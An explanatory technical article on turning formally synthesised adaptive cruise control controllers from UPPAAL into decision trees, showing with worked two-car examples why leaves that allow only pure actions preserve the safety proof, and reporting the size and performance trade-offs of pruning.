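# Decision-tree policies for adaptive cruise control, and how to check that they keep the original controller's safety

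## Cruise control, decision trees and what "safe" means

Adaptive cruise control is a driver-assistance system that holds a speed set by the driver when the road ahead is empty, and slows the car to keep a gap when its sensor detects a slower car in front. Production cars have offered it since the mid-1990s. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) translated the international standard for these systems into formal logic. They express the gap as a time, calculated by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the following car's speed. To keep passengers comfortable, the system normally uses much less than the full force of the brakes (Nilsson and colleagues cap the braking force at 0.3 g, roughly 3 m/s²), so they do not count it as an active safety system. They still expect manufacturers to treat its software as safety-related, because it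 moves the car.

A decision-tree policy is one way to write the rule that an adaptive cruise control system uses to decide whether to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. It is a chart of yes-or-no questions about speeds and distance, and every path through it ends in an action or a set of actions. Researchers usually derive the tree from an existing controller, either a very long computed table or a trained neural network, because nobody can read the table or the network. The table may come with a proof that the car never gets too close to the one ahead, but whether that proof still covers the tree depends on how researchers derived the tree.

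### A road with two cars

Much of the work on such trees uses a reduced version of the task, with one lane and two cars. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019), in *SOS*, call the cars Ego and Front. The controller drives Ego, and the environment drives Front, which may brake or accelerate at any time and which the controller cannot influence. The state consists of Ego's speed e, Front's speed f and the distance d between them. Each car can brake (an acceleration of −2), hold its speed (0) or accelerate (+2).

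UPPAAL, the project behind a family of tools for checking and computing controllers, publishes a model of this kind among its examples. Both cars choose an acceleration once per second, a fixed interval called the control period. Ego chooses first, without knowing what Front will do. Front then chooses, and its choice may be the worst one for Ego. Both cars keep their accelerations for the whole second. Each car's new speed is its old speed plus its acceleration. The new distance is the old distance plus the average of f − e at the start and end of the second, which is exact when the accelerations are constant. For example, suppose Ego drives at 8 and Front at 4, with a distance of 30. If Ego holds its speed while Front brakes to 2, f − e goes from −4 to −6 and the distance shrinks by 5, to 25.

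Production systems must also cope with noise and delays, and *Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) cites earlier work on these problems. They must also cope with a human driver. When Althoff, Maierhofer and Pek surveyed the systems on the market in *Provably-Correct and Comfortable Adaptive Cruise Control*, those systems still required a driver's supervision. The simplified model leaves out noise, delays and the driver, so Ego knows the three numbers exactly and acts on them at once.

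### Free of collision and already lost

A safety property is a condition that must hold at every moment of every run. In UPPAAL's model, the condition is d > 5. Some reasonable requirements for a cruise controller don't have this form. Nilsson and colleagues require that the time gap never fall below a minimum, which is a safety property. They also require that the car eventually settle at the gap the driver wants, which is not a safety property because no finite stretch of driving can show that the car will never settle.

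"Every moment" includes the time between two decisions, as Ashok and colleagues state in their definition. Suppose the distance is 5.4 and Ego is 2 faster than Front when Ego brakes and Front accelerates. One second later the distance is 5.4 again, but halfway through that second it was 4.9.

When Ego picks its actions at random, UPPAAL estimates a probability of about 85% that the distance falls to 5 or below within 100 seconds, so whether the property holds depends on the controller. Checking only that the current distance is safe is not enough, because cars need room to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but which no controller can keep from crashing. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*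 (Derajić, 2026) notes that for robots, too, whether a safe continuation exists depends on speed, orientation and the motion of the obstacle as well as on the distance.

A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops. With b = 2, a car at speed 10 needs 25 to stop and a car at speed 4 needs 4. Suppose Ego drives at 10 and Front at 4, with a distance of 20 between them, four times the required minimum of 5. If both start braking at the same instant and brake until they stop, the final distance would be 20 + 4 − 25 = −1, so the cars collide even though Ego took the best available action throughout. At these speeds, Ego needs a distance above 26 to be sure of keeping more than 5.

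For cars that can stop but not reverse, two conditions together describe the states that are still all right:

- d > 5, and
- d + f²/4 − e²/4 > 5.

The second line is the distance that remains once both cars have braked to a stop. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a study that uses a theorem prover for systems mixing software and physics, builds its two-car model on the same pair of conditions: far enough apart now, and far enough apart after both have braked. Ego's speed enters as a square, which is why a little extra speed costs a lot of room. (UPPAAL's own model lets cars drive backwards. There the worst case runs on until both cars have reached their minimum speed, and Ego needs more distance than the formula gives.)

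The general notion behind this is the safe set, W. A state belongs to W if d > 5 holds in it and Ego has some action such that, whatever Front does, the distance stays above 5 during the next second and the next state is also in W. W is the largest set of states with that property. If Ego starts in W, it can keep the distance above 5 forever by choosing such an action every second. From any state outside W, Front can eventually force the distance to 5 or less, whatever controller Ego uses. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) and Hobbs and colleagues call the largest such set the viability kernel. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), a case study on autonomous driving, describes it as the winning set of a game between the controller and the disturbance, which here correspond to Ego and Front. Some authors instead use "safe set" for the larger set of states in which the safety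 condition holds at present.

A proof of safety therefore always includes a condition on where the car starts. Nilsson and colleagues point out that no controller can prevent a collision if a slow car cuts in directly in front of a fast one, so they have to assume that cars cut in only where their controller can still prevent one.

### Controllers as tables, networks and trees

*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021), which describes a program for turning controllers into trees, defines a controller as a function C that gives, for each state s, a non-empty set C(s) of actions. If C(s) contains several actions, the controller is permissive, and any of them may be taken. The most permissive safe controller allows, in each state of W, every action after which the car is certain to remain in W. Permissiveness is useful because safety is seldom the only goal. Ego should also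 stay reasonably close to Front, and a second program can pick the safe actions that keep the distance small.

Here is a small piece of such a controller, worked out from the two braking conditions above for Front at speed 4.

| | d = 20 | d = 24 | d = 30 | d = 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego at 4 | all three | all three | all three | all three |
| Ego at 8 | brake | brake | brake, hold | brake, hold |

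Suppose Ego's speed is 8 and the distance is 24. If Ego holds its speed and Front brakes, the next state has Ego at 8, Front at 2 and a distance of 19. Then 19 + 1 − 16 = 4, which is too little, so Ego's only safe action is to brake.

Eight entries are easy to understand, but the cruise controller that Ashok and colleagues start from in *dtControl 2.0*, computed by a tool called UPPAAL Stratego, is a table of 300,000 lines and 418 megabytes. Anyone can check a single line, but a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 800 hours and would still not know the rule behind the entries, because the table only lists individual cases. The size is also a practical problem, because the small computers inside vehicles and machines often have only a few kilobytes of memory.

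A neural network is far more compact, but it is opaque for a different reason. It passes the three numbers through layers of weighted sums to compute its output, and no single weight corresponds to a rule like "brake if the gap is below 25". Hobbs and colleagues note that such controllers are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

In a decision tree, each inner node holds a predicate, which is a question with the answer yes or no, and each leaf holds a non-empty set of actions. In the simplest kind of tree every predicate compares one variable with a constant. This tree of five nodes, two inner ones and three leaves, reproduces the eight entries above:

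```
e ≤ 6 ?
├─ yes: brake, hold or accelerate
└─ no:  d ≤ 27 ?
        ├─ yes: brake
        └─ no:  brake or hold
```

With Ego at 8, Front at 4 and a distance of 30, the first test at the top of the tree is whether 8 is at most 6. It isn't, so the lower branch applies, and the next test is whether 30 is at most 27. It isn't, which leads to a leaf that allows Ego to brake or hold. These two tests are the reason for the decision, and an engineer can dispute them. A programmer can copy the tree into a car's software as a few nested if-statements.

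Programs grow such trees from the top down. They begin with all states in one node, try out many predicates, keep the one that sorts the states best, and then treat each of the two resulting groups in the same way. A group in which all states have the same set of actions becomes a leaf. The usual measure of "best" is entropy, which is 0 for a group whose states all agree and grows with the disorder. For a group of states in which the action set B has the share p(B), the entropy is

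H = −Σ p(B) · log₂ p(B),

with the sum running over all action sets that occur in the group. The score of a predicate is the average entropy of the two groups it creates, each weighted by its number of states, and the lowest score wins.

In the small table, half of the states allow all three actions, a quarter allow only braking and a quarter allow braking or holding, so H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The predicate d ≤ 27 splits the table into two groups of four, each divided evenly between two action sets. Each group has an entropy of 1, so the score is 1. The predicate e ≤ 6 puts the four entries for speed 4 into a group of entropy 0 and the four entries for speed 8 into a group of entropy 1, which averages 0.5. Because this score is lower, e ≤ 6 goes at the top of the tree. In the group that is still mixed, d ≤ 27 reduces the entropy to 0, which completes the tree.

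This procedure is greedy and may not find the smallest tree. Finding the smallest tree is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for large tables. If neighbouring states have little in common, the tree can be as large as the table.

The little tree is correct for the eight states from which it was grown, but not for all others, and its constants 6 and 27 are midpoints between neighbouring entries. For Ego at 8 and a distance of 26, it makes the harmless mistake of allowing only braking, although holding would be safe too. For Ego at 6 and a distance of 20, it allows acceleration, and if Front brakes in that second, Ego is at 8, Front at 2 and the distance at 16. Then 16 + 1 − 16 = 1, and the car has left the safe set. In most of machine learning, people want a tree to generalise to unseen cases, but a tree that has to preserve a proof must cover every state the proof covers.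 Ashok and colleagues stress that their program represents the table and does not generalise from it.

### Same action, allowed action, safe car

Suppose a tree policy T is built from an original controller C. Three claims about T sound similar. The first is that T gives the *same* actions as C, so T(s) = C(s) in every state s. The second is that T gives at least one action in every state and only actions that C *allows*, so T(s) is a non-empty subset of C(s). The third, which does not involve C, is that a car controlled by T *stays safe*, meaning that d > 5 holds throughout every run from the permitted starting states.

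If T gives the same actions as C, it gives only allowed actions, but it can also do so without matching C. For example, a tree that always brakes where C allows either braking or holding differs from C in many states but never takes a forbidden action. If C is safe, giving only allowed actions is enough to make T safe, because the proof for C covers every run in which Ego picks from the allowed actions.

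A tree that agrees with the original controller in most states can still be unsafe. If it gives an allowed action on 99.9% of 300,000 lines, it gives a forbidden one on the other 300, and those may well lie at the edge of the safe set, where one second of the wrong action is enough to cause a crash. Standard tree-learning software can make this error because it labels each leaf by majority. Ashok and colleagues describe a leaf with ten states, eight of which allow a certain action. The majority rule would permit the action in all ten. Their own trees permit an action in a leaf only if every state there allows it.

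A tree whose policy includes actions that C forbids can still drive safely. If C is the most permissive safe controller, a forbidden action lets Front respond in a way that takes the car out of the safe set, so the tree is safe only if the car never reaches a state where the tree would choose such an action. If C is more cautious than it needs to be, the tree may break C's rules quite often without danger. Deciding either case requires knowing how the cars move. Hobbs and colleagues make the general point that safety is a property of the closed loop, meaning the controller together with the system it steers, and not of the controller alone.

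When the original controller is a neural network, we usually can't argue that a tree is safe because it copies a safe controller. The network gives one action per state and typically comes without a safety proof, so a tree that copied it perfectly could also copy its crashes. The only claim worth proving is then that the car stays safe when the tree drives it.

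## The original controller: a safe cruise controller computed from a model

Most of the tree policies for cruise control are based on a controller that Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist published in 2015, or on a later version of it. They described the two cars and the condition d > 5 in a model, and two programs from the UPPAAL family computed the controller's rules from it. UPPAAL Tiga computes which actions keep Ego safe in each state, and these actions form a permissive controller. UPPAAL Stratego then learns which of those safe actions let Ego follow Front closely, which gives a second controller with a single safe action per state. Researchers have since turned both controllers into trees.

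### The game against Front

Tiga solves timed games, models of two players whose moves depend on clocks. Gu, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *CommonUppRoad* that one player picks the controllable actions to reach a goal. All other actions either happen at random or come from an opponent who wants the first player to fail. In the cruise model, Ego's three accelerations are controllable and Front's three are not.

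The full model also contains probabilities, because Front picks its acceleration at random. Tiga ignores these probabilities and treats Front as an opponent that will take any possible action, however unlikely, whenever it harms Ego. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues note that safety depends only on which actions are possible, not on how likely they are.

The proof therefore holds however Front drives, but only within the model's limits, one of which is that Front cannot brake harder than 2 m/s². Suppose a real Front could brake at 4 m/s², both cars drive at 10, and neither can go below a speed of −6. Even if Ego brakes at the same instant as Front, the gap shrinks by 32 before both cars reach −6, so Ego needs a distance above 37. Under the model's assumptions, any distance above 5 is enough in that situation. The model also contained a bug, which Ashok and colleagues later found while studying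 a tree made from the controller computed from it.

The cars' speed limits differ between versions of the model. In *SOS* they are 20 m/s forwards and 10 m/s backwards. UPPAAL reports speed differences of up to 30 between the cars in its example, which fits those limits. *dtControl 2.0* restricts speeds to the range from −6 to 14, so the difference cannot exceed 20. Ego's sensor reaches 200 m in *SOS*. Once Front is beyond the sensor's range, UPPAAL's model stops tracking the distance and stores it as one more than the range.

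### Working backwards from the lost states

Tiga has to find the safe set. The principle is to start at the other end, with the states that are already lost:

1. Mark every state with d ≤ 5 as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, for each action Ego could take, Front has a reply that leads to a lost state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

Each repetition extends the check one second further ahead. The procedure must end because the model has a finite number of whole-number states. The states still unmarked when it ends form the safe set.

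For example, suppose Ego drives at 8 and Front at 4, and the lowest speed is −6. Ego's best action is to brake and Front's most harmful reply is to brake too, so Ego stays 4 faster and the gap shrinks by 4 every second. After one round, all distances up to 9 are lost for this pair of speeds. After two rounds the limit is 13, and after five it is 25. By then Front has reached its lowest speed of −6, while Ego is at −2 and still braking. The gap shrinks by only 3 and then 1 over the next two seconds, which raises the limit to 28 and then 29. Further rounds do not change the limit, so Ego needs a distance above 29. If the cars could stop but not reverse, a distance above 17 would be enough at the same starting speeds.

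Tiga does not visit the states one at a time. It uses symbolic techniques, which treat a whole set of states as one object described by conditions on the variables. The user only has to type one line:

`strategy safe = control: A[] dist > 5`

"A[]" means at every moment of every run, and "control:" is the instruction to find a strategy for Ego that keeps the condition true whatever Front does. Tiga finds such a strategy for the cruise model, and Stratego stores it under the name "safe".

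This strategy keeps every safe action in each state, although a proof of safety would need only one, so it is the most permissive safe controller. UPPAAL also ran ten 100-second simulations with the strategy, and the distance stayed above 5 in all of them. These runs check that the model behaves as its builders intended, but they could not have established safety.

### Both cars at 10: a worked example

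This example shows which actions are safe at which distances. Both cars drive at 10, the lowest speed is −6 as in *dtControl 2.0*, and the minimum distance is 5 as in UPPAAL's model. The results follow from the model's equations and are not taken from any of the papers.

The backward search can be replaced here by a short calculation, which Ashok and colleagues describe in *dtControl 2.0*. The worst thing Front can do is brake all the time. After the coming second, the best thing Ego can do is brake as well. An action is therefore safe if the distance stays above 5 when Ego takes that action for one second and then brakes until both cars have reached their lowest speed. While the accelerations a_E (Ego's) and a_F (Front's) stay constant, the distance after t seconds is

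d_new = d + (f − e) · t + ½ · (a_F − a_E) · t².

If Ego accelerates, then after one second it drives at 12 and Front at 8. The speed difference has grown from 0 to 4, so the gap has shrunk by 2. Now both cars brake. Front takes seven seconds to get from 8 to −6, and Ego stays 4 faster throughout, so the gap shrinks by another 28. Ego is then at −2 and takes two more seconds to reach −6, which shrinks the gap by another 4. The total is 34. The same steps give the other two rows.

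| Ego's action in the first second | Gap lost in that second | Lost while both brake | Lost after Front reaches −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate | 2 | 28 | 4 | 34 |
| hold | 1 | 14 | 1 | 16 |
| brake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Braking is therefore safe at any distance above 5, holding the speed only above 21, and accelerating only above 39. The permissive controller allows each action at every distance where it is safe.

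Most of the distance Ego loses by accelerating is lost long after the decision. The gap shrinks by only 2 in the second when Ego accelerates, but Ego keeps the extra speed until Front can slow down no further. The lowest speed therefore matters a lot, even though neither car is near it when Ego decides.

| Lowest speed | Holding is safe above | Accelerating is safe above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reversing) | 15 | 27 |
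| −6 (*dtControl 2.0*) | 21 | 39 |
| −10 (*SOS*) | 25 | 47 |

One formula covers all of these cases. If Ego is at least as fast as Front and both brake down to a lowest speed m, the gap shrinks by

((e − m)² − (f − m)²) / 4.

With m = 0, this is the difference between the two braking distances. For a fixed speed difference r = e − f, the loss is smallest when Front already drives at m, and it is then r²/4. UPPAAL's example provides an independent check by computing the smallest distance that can occur under the safe strategy for each speed difference. Where Ego is faster, the resulting curve is quadratic, which matches the formula.

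### Learning to follow without giving up safety

The safe strategy allows poor driving. Ego may stay where it is or drive backwards, because both keep the distance above 5. When Ego picks at random among the allowed actions, the average distance in UPPAAL's example is 138.

Stratego improves on this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions in many simulated runs and shifts towards those with better results. Here it tries to minimise D, the distance added up over 100 seconds of driving. Stratego now uses Front's probabilities again, because the aim is to drive well on average as well as to survive the worst case. In the version of UPPAAL that Gu and colleagues describe, the program divides the states into regions and estimates the expected D for each action in each region. It divides the regions more finely as it simulates more runs. Its internal data already look like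 decision trees, one per action, but their leaves hold estimates of D, so finding out what Ego will do requires looking up the state in every tree and comparing the estimates.

The words "under safe" in the learning query restrict the program to actions that the safe strategy allows. With this restriction, the average distance falls from 138 to 24. The speed difference between Ego and Front, which ranged from −22 to 30 under the safe strategy, stays between −4 and 4.

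The learned controller is safe because it only picks actions from the safe strategy, and it would remain so even if the learning had gone badly. The average of 24, by contrast, is an estimate from simulations in which Front chooses at random. Behind a driver with other habits, Ego might follow at a larger distance, but within the model's limits it would still never come too close.

Another example on UPPAAL's page shows what happens without the restriction. A traveller has to reach a destination within 60 minutes and can go by bike, car or train. A strategy that Stratego trained only for speed takes 15.4 minutes on average, but about 6% of the trips miss the deadline because the car gets stuck in traffic. A strategy that is certain to arrive on time takes about 33 minutes. When Stratego learns within that safe strategy, the average drops to 22.4 minutes and the certainty remains. (A statistical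 check of this last strategy gives only "more than 0.99", because no number of simulated trips can show that a failure is impossible.)

Gu and colleagues compare the permissive controller to a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions while another program learns or drives. The game solver computes which actions to block, so the user doesn't have to work them out by hand. But someone must still write a model that the solver can handle.

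### The time between two decisions

Tiga calculates with whole numbers at whole seconds. For the two cars, the results are exact at those moments, which UPPAAL's builders confirmed by plotting the whole-number distance against the continuous one. But the calculation leaves out what happens between whole seconds, and the safety property covers that time too.

In this model the omission is harmless if the cars start from whole-number distances and even speeds. Within each second, the distance then falls at most 0.5 below the smaller of its values at the start and end. The largest dip occurs when Ego is 2 faster than Front, Ego brakes and Front accelerates. A controller that keeps the distance at 6 or more at every decision therefore keeps it at 5.5 or more in between. But real distances are not restricted to whole numbers, and the same dip from 5.4 would bring the distance to 4.9, which is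 below 5. Other systems also have less convenient equations.

For the main cruise model in *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues use a later version of the controller that covers this time with a guaranteed Euler method. Euler's method follows a changing quantity in small steps and treats its rate of change as constant within each step. The ordinary method gives an approximation with an unknown error. The guaranteed method adds a bound on the error, and the construction then goes as follows:

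- Replace each exact value, such as the distance, by an interval with a lower and an upper bound.
- Compute new bounds that contain every value the quantity can take at any moment of the next second, from any starting point in the old interval.
- Round the lower bound down and the upper bound up to whole numbers, so that Tiga can work with them.
- Let Front take any action that would be possible for at least one value in the interval.

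Tiga then solves the game using the bounds. If the lower bound on the distance stays above 5, the real distance also stays above 5 at every moment, even when the starting values are not whole numbers. The error bounds and rounding can bring the lower bound down to 5 while the real distance is still greater, so the controller is more cautious than the physics requires.

*SOS* reports the summed distance to Front for the learned controllers, without simplification of the safe strategy. It was 1,855 for the version that checks only the moments of decision and 2,627 for the version with the Euler method, about 40% more. Some of that difference may be due to chance in the learning, but one would expect an increase because the Euler version allows fewer actions.

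The distance between two cars with constant accelerations follows the exact formula given above, so there is no need to approximate it. Goorden, Larsen and colleagues, in *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, use such exact solutions to derive the whole-number bounds for Tiga. They compare their method with the Euler method on cruise control and on ponds that hold back storm water.

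### A table of 418 megabytes

Stratego writes its result as a long list. *SOS* reports 5,931,154 entries for the learned controller with the Euler method. Of these, 304,752, about one in nineteen, cover situations in which Ego has a decision to make. Without the Euler method, the list has 1,790,034 entries, but almost the same number, 308,216, involve a decision.

The permissive controller in *dtControl 2.0*, the 418-megabyte table, covers a similar number of states (295,615). The table uses about 1,400 bytes per state, far more than is needed to store two speeds, a distance and up to three actions, so most of the file must be something other than the decisions.

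The table also has more states than the physics requires. Which actions are safe depends only on the two cars' speeds and the distance between them. If speeds run from −6 to 14 in steps of 2, each car has 11 possible speeds. With 195 whole-number distances from 6 to 200, there are 11 · 11 · 195 = 23,595 combinations, less than a tenth of the table. The remaining lines probably come from additional variables, which make the table repeat the same answers many times. *SOS* lists five variables for the cruise model without the Euler method and seven with it.

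Such tables grow quickly as cars are added. A third car would add another speed and another distance, multiplying the 23,595 combinations by up to 2,145 (11 speeds · 195 distances), to roughly 50 million. Gu and colleagues want to compute controllers for real road layouts with many vehicles, and they expect this growth to limit the exact search for safe strategies.

Even the simple case where both cars drive at 10 takes up at least 195 lines, one for each distance, but two distance thresholds, 21 and 39, are enough to reproduce them all.

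## Rewriting the controller's table as a tree

A person can find thresholds such as 21 and 39 with a little physics, but the full table mixes all speeds and distances, and the physics of many other systems is harder to work with. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues therefore used a tree-learning program to find the questions from the table alone. They wanted a tree that was small enough for a car's computer and kept the original controller's safety without a new proof.

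### Training on every state

Each line of the table serves as one training example, consisting of a state and the set of actions that the original controller C allows there. The program is a modified version of CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, and every question compares one variable with a constant. It calculates entropy action by action instead of for whole sets of actions. If p(a) is the share of states in the group that allow action a, the entropy is

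H = −Σ [p(a) · log₂ p(a) + (1 − p(a)) · log₂(1 − p(a))],

with the sum running over the actions.

When both cars travel at speed 10, the whole-number distances from 6 to 39 give 34 states. C allows braking in all 34, holding in the 18 states from 22 to 39, and accelerating in none. Braking and accelerating add nothing to the entropy because braking is always allowed and accelerating never is. Holding adds almost a full bit because it is allowed in about half the states. The question d ≤ 21 separates the 16 states where holding is forbidden from the 18 where it is allowed, so the entropy drops to 0 on both sides.

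Tree-learning programs usually guard against overfitting, which means fitting the training examples so closely, errors included, that the tree does badly on new cases. The controller's table contains no measurement errors and already lists every state of the model, so the tree should fit it perfectly. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, name this as the main difference between representing a controller and ordinary tree learning, and conclude that the usual algorithms need to be evaluated again for this purpose. Guarding against overfitting can make the tree larger. In *dtControl 2.0*, Ashok and colleagues took seven models from another field and tried a variant of entropy designed to prevent overfitting. The tree grew every time, in one case to 416 nodes instead of 222.

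The table lists only whole numbers. For the values in between, *SOS* relies on the guaranteed Euler method.

### Why pure actions keep the car safe

Once the tree has stopped growing, the program determines which actions each leaf allows. For every action, it counts how many of the leaf's states forbid it and how many allow it. Ashok and colleagues call an action pure if no state in the leaf forbids it, and their tree allows only pure actions. If the 34 states above ended up in one leaf, all 34 would allow braking, 18 would allow holding and 16 would forbid it, and all 34 would forbid accelerating, so braking would be the only pure action.

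This rule is enough to retain safety, and the proof is short. Write T(s) for the actions that the tree allows in state s. By the pure-action rule, T(s) contains exactly those actions that C allows in every state of the leaf. Since s is itself one of those states,

T(s) ⊆ C(s).

Suppose the tree controls Ego, starting from a state s₀ in the table. Ego takes some action from T(s₀). C also allows that action, and Front can respond in the same ways under either controller. The next state, s₁, can therefore also occur under C, so the table has a line for it. The same argument applies to s₁ and every later state, so every run of the tree is also a run of C. Since the distance stays above 5 in every run of C, it stays above 5 in every run of the tree. This includes the time between decisions, because Ego holds the same action for the same second in both cases.

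The argument also holds only if T(s) is non-empty, since Ego must always have an action available. A leaf without any pure action would violate this condition, but the program can detect such a leaf as soon as it creates one.

C may have runs that the tree lacks. Losing them cannot endanger the car, but it can make the car drive worse.

### What a majority vote would do

Standard tree-learning software labels each leaf by majority. In the leaf with the 34 states, holding has a majority of 18 to 16, so the leaf would allow Ego to hold its speed at every distance from 6 to 39.

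Suppose the distance is 10. Ego holds its speed at 10 for one second while Front brakes to 8, and the distance shrinks to 9. Even if Ego then brakes as hard as it can, it stays 2 faster than Front for as long as Front keeps braking, so the distance shrinks by 2 every second. The distance reaches 5 at the end of the third second, which already violates the safety property, and the cars collide halfway through the sixth.

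The proof fails at its first step here because T(s) now contains an action that C(s) does not. Requiring a larger majority would not fix this unless the vote had to be unanimous.

If the tree grows until all entropies are 0, the two rules give the same result, because all the states in a leaf have the same entry in the controller's table. But Ashok and colleagues note that tree-learning programs usually have settings that stop the growth earlier. If growth stops early, whether the tree is safe depends on which rule is used.

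### Two ways to make the tree smaller

The pure-action rule also works for mixed leaves, so the tree does not have to reproduce the whole table. *SOS* uses two methods, with parameters k and p, to make the tree smaller.

While growing the tree, the program splits a group only if it has an entropy above 0 and at least k states, where k is the minimum split size. With k = 2, the tree grows to its full size. With k = 35, the group of 34 states stays together as one leaf that allows only braking. This removes one question from the tree, but the tree no longer allows holding at distances 22 to 39. If k is too large, some leaves have no pure action left. In the cruise model, this could happen to a leaf that combines states where Ego must brake with states where Ego is already at its lowest speed and cannot brake.

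The other method, safe pruning, starts from a finished tree and runs for p rounds. In each round, the program looks at every question whose answers both lead to leaves. If the two leaves share at least one action, it replaces the question and both leaves with a single leaf that allows only the shared actions. Otherwise, it changes nothing. The new leaf allows nothing that either old leaf forbade, so T(s) ⊆ C(s) still holds.

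For two cars at speed 10, the complete tree has five nodes:

```
d ≤ 39 ?
├─ yes: d ≤ 21 ?
│       ├─ yes: brake
│       └─ no:  brake or hold
└─ no:  brake, hold or accelerate
```

The first round of pruning merges the two leaves under d ≤ 21. They share only braking, so Ego must now brake at every distance up to 39 but still has a free choice beyond that. The second round merges the remaining two leaves, which also share only braking. The resulting single-leaf tree is safe but useless for following a car, because Ego must brake at any distance, even with Front 200 m ahead.

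Both methods work by giving up allowed actions, so the original controller must allow more than one action in some states. If it allows only one action per state, two neighbouring leaves of its tree have no common action to keep, because the program would not have separated them if their actions were the same. A mixed leaf would have no action that is allowed in all its states, and choosing one by majority vote would be unsafe.

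Stratego's learned controller, the one that follows Front closely, is of this kind. Ashok and colleagues therefore shrink it indirectly:

1. Build a tree from the permissive safe controller, using the chosen k and p.
2. Let Stratego learn again how to follow Front, this time choosing only among the actions that the smaller tree allows.
3. Turn the newly learned controller into a tree that reproduces it exactly.

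The final tree picks one of the actions that the pruned tree allows, and the pruned tree allows only actions that C allows, so the final tree is also safe. It tends to be smaller because Stratego had fewer actions to choose from. But the new controller may have to brake in states where the old one would have held its speed.

### A tree of 2,713 nodes

Without any shrinking, the tree for the learned cruise controller has 2,713 nodes, of which 1,356 are questions and 1,357 are leaves. Stratego's list has 5,931,154 entries, and 304,752 of them involve a decision, or about 112 for each node in the tree. The tree is small enough for a car's computer but too large for a person to take in. Trees that can use formulas as questions need far fewer nodes.

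*SOS* also compares the tree with a binary decision diagram (BDD), an older format for storing large tables compactly. A BDD is also a chart of yes-or-no questions, but each question is about a single bit of a binary number, and the questions come in the same order on every path. Unlike a tree, a BDD stores identical parts of the chart only once, and several paths can lead to the same part.

The comparison covers the heating of a two-room flat, a system that keeps the water in two connected tanks within limits, and two versions of the cruise model. The size of a binary decision diagram (BDD) depends strongly on the order of its questions, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Ashok and colleagues therefore built each BDD 40 times from random starting orders and improved each one with a standard reordering method.

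| Model | Entries with a decision | BDD nodes (smallest / median / largest) | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 304,752 | 3,470 / 4,728 / 4,742 | 2,713 |
| Cruise control without the Euler method | 308,216 | 3,718 / 5,066 / 5,890 | 2,899 |
| Two tanks | 23,182 | 65 / 69 / 91 | 1 |
| Two rooms | 509,715 | 16,370 / 20,214 / 25,909 | 487 |

For cruise control, the tree is about 22% smaller than the best of the 40 BDDs. The difference in the number of questions is even larger, because half of the tree's nodes are leaves, while almost all of a BDD's nodes are questions. Building and reordering a single BDD also took roughly ten times as long as learning the tree.

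One reason for the difference is that a tree can compare a number with a threshold in one test, while a BDD may need several because it tests individual bits. For example, distances up to 200 need eight bits, and a BDD may have to check seven of them to determine whether a distance is at most 21. Engineers can also interpret a test on distance more easily than tests on its bits. A BDD can also be larger because it must give an output for bit patterns that represent no state in the table. In the two-tank system, the controller takes the same action in every state of the table, so the tree is a single leaf, but the BDD needs at least 65 nodes to handle those extra patterns.

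A tree might shrink further if identical parts were stored only once, as in a BDD. In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues expected little from this, because different branches of a tree use different questions and identical parts are therefore rare. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) later tried it in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. They keep the tree's questions, put them in one fixed order and merge identical parts. For the permissive cruise controller of *dtControl 2.0*, the tree has 493 questions. The fixed order at first raises this number to 1,091, and a better order lowers it to 554. Removing branches that contradict themselves, such as one that requires a distance of at most 19 but above 20, brings it to 479. Ignoring states outside the table brings it to 476, which is 3% fewer than in the original tree.

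The expectation was therefore right for cruise control, but not in every case. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced 8,648 questions to 344 for a controller that heats a ten-room building.

The learned controller gives only one action per state, yet its tree is much larger than the permissive controller's, which has 987 nodes in *dtControl*. The two controllers come from different versions of the model, but that probably does not account for all of the difference. The permissive controller follows directly from the physics, so its actions change at regular thresholds. The learned controller comes from simulated runs, and where two actions are about equally good, chance may decide which one Stratego selects. *dtControl* gives an extreme example of how much such irregularity can enlarge a tree. When Ashok and colleagues picked one allowed action at random in each state of the permissive controller,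 the tree grew to 382,737 nodes, more than the 295,615 lines of the table, though it would have been just as safe.

### What the smaller trees cost

In *SOS*, Ashok and colleagues measured how well each final tree follows Front by summing the distance between the cars over a run, so a lower number is better. Each cell of this table gives the tree's number of nodes, then its summed distance.

| Minimum split size k | No pruning (p = 0) | One round (p = 1) | Two rounds (p = 2) |
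|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,713 / 2,627 | 1,725 / 3,618 | 1,267 / 4,240 |
| 10 | 2,705 / 2,696 | 1,733 / 3,596 | 1,249 / 4,210 |
| 20 | 2,667 / 2,778 | 1,733 / 3,625 | 1,131 / 14,039 |
| 90 | 2,455 / 3,006 | 1,323 / 3,741 | 923 / 14,077 |
| 100 | 1,929 / 3,030 | 1,023 / 14,061 | 877 / 14,292 |

At first, the summed distance rises gradually as the tree shrinks. With k = 10 and two rounds of pruning, the tree has 1,249 nodes, less than half the original number, and the summed distance rises by 60%, to 4,210. Raising k from 10 to 20 removes another 118 nodes but more than triples the summed distance, to 14,039.

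Chance in the learning is very unlikely to explain this jump. The results for two rounds of pruning with k between 20 and 100, and for one round with k = 100, all lie between 14,037 and 14,292. In the model without the Euler method, the summed distance also jumps when k reaches 20 with two rounds and 100 with one round.

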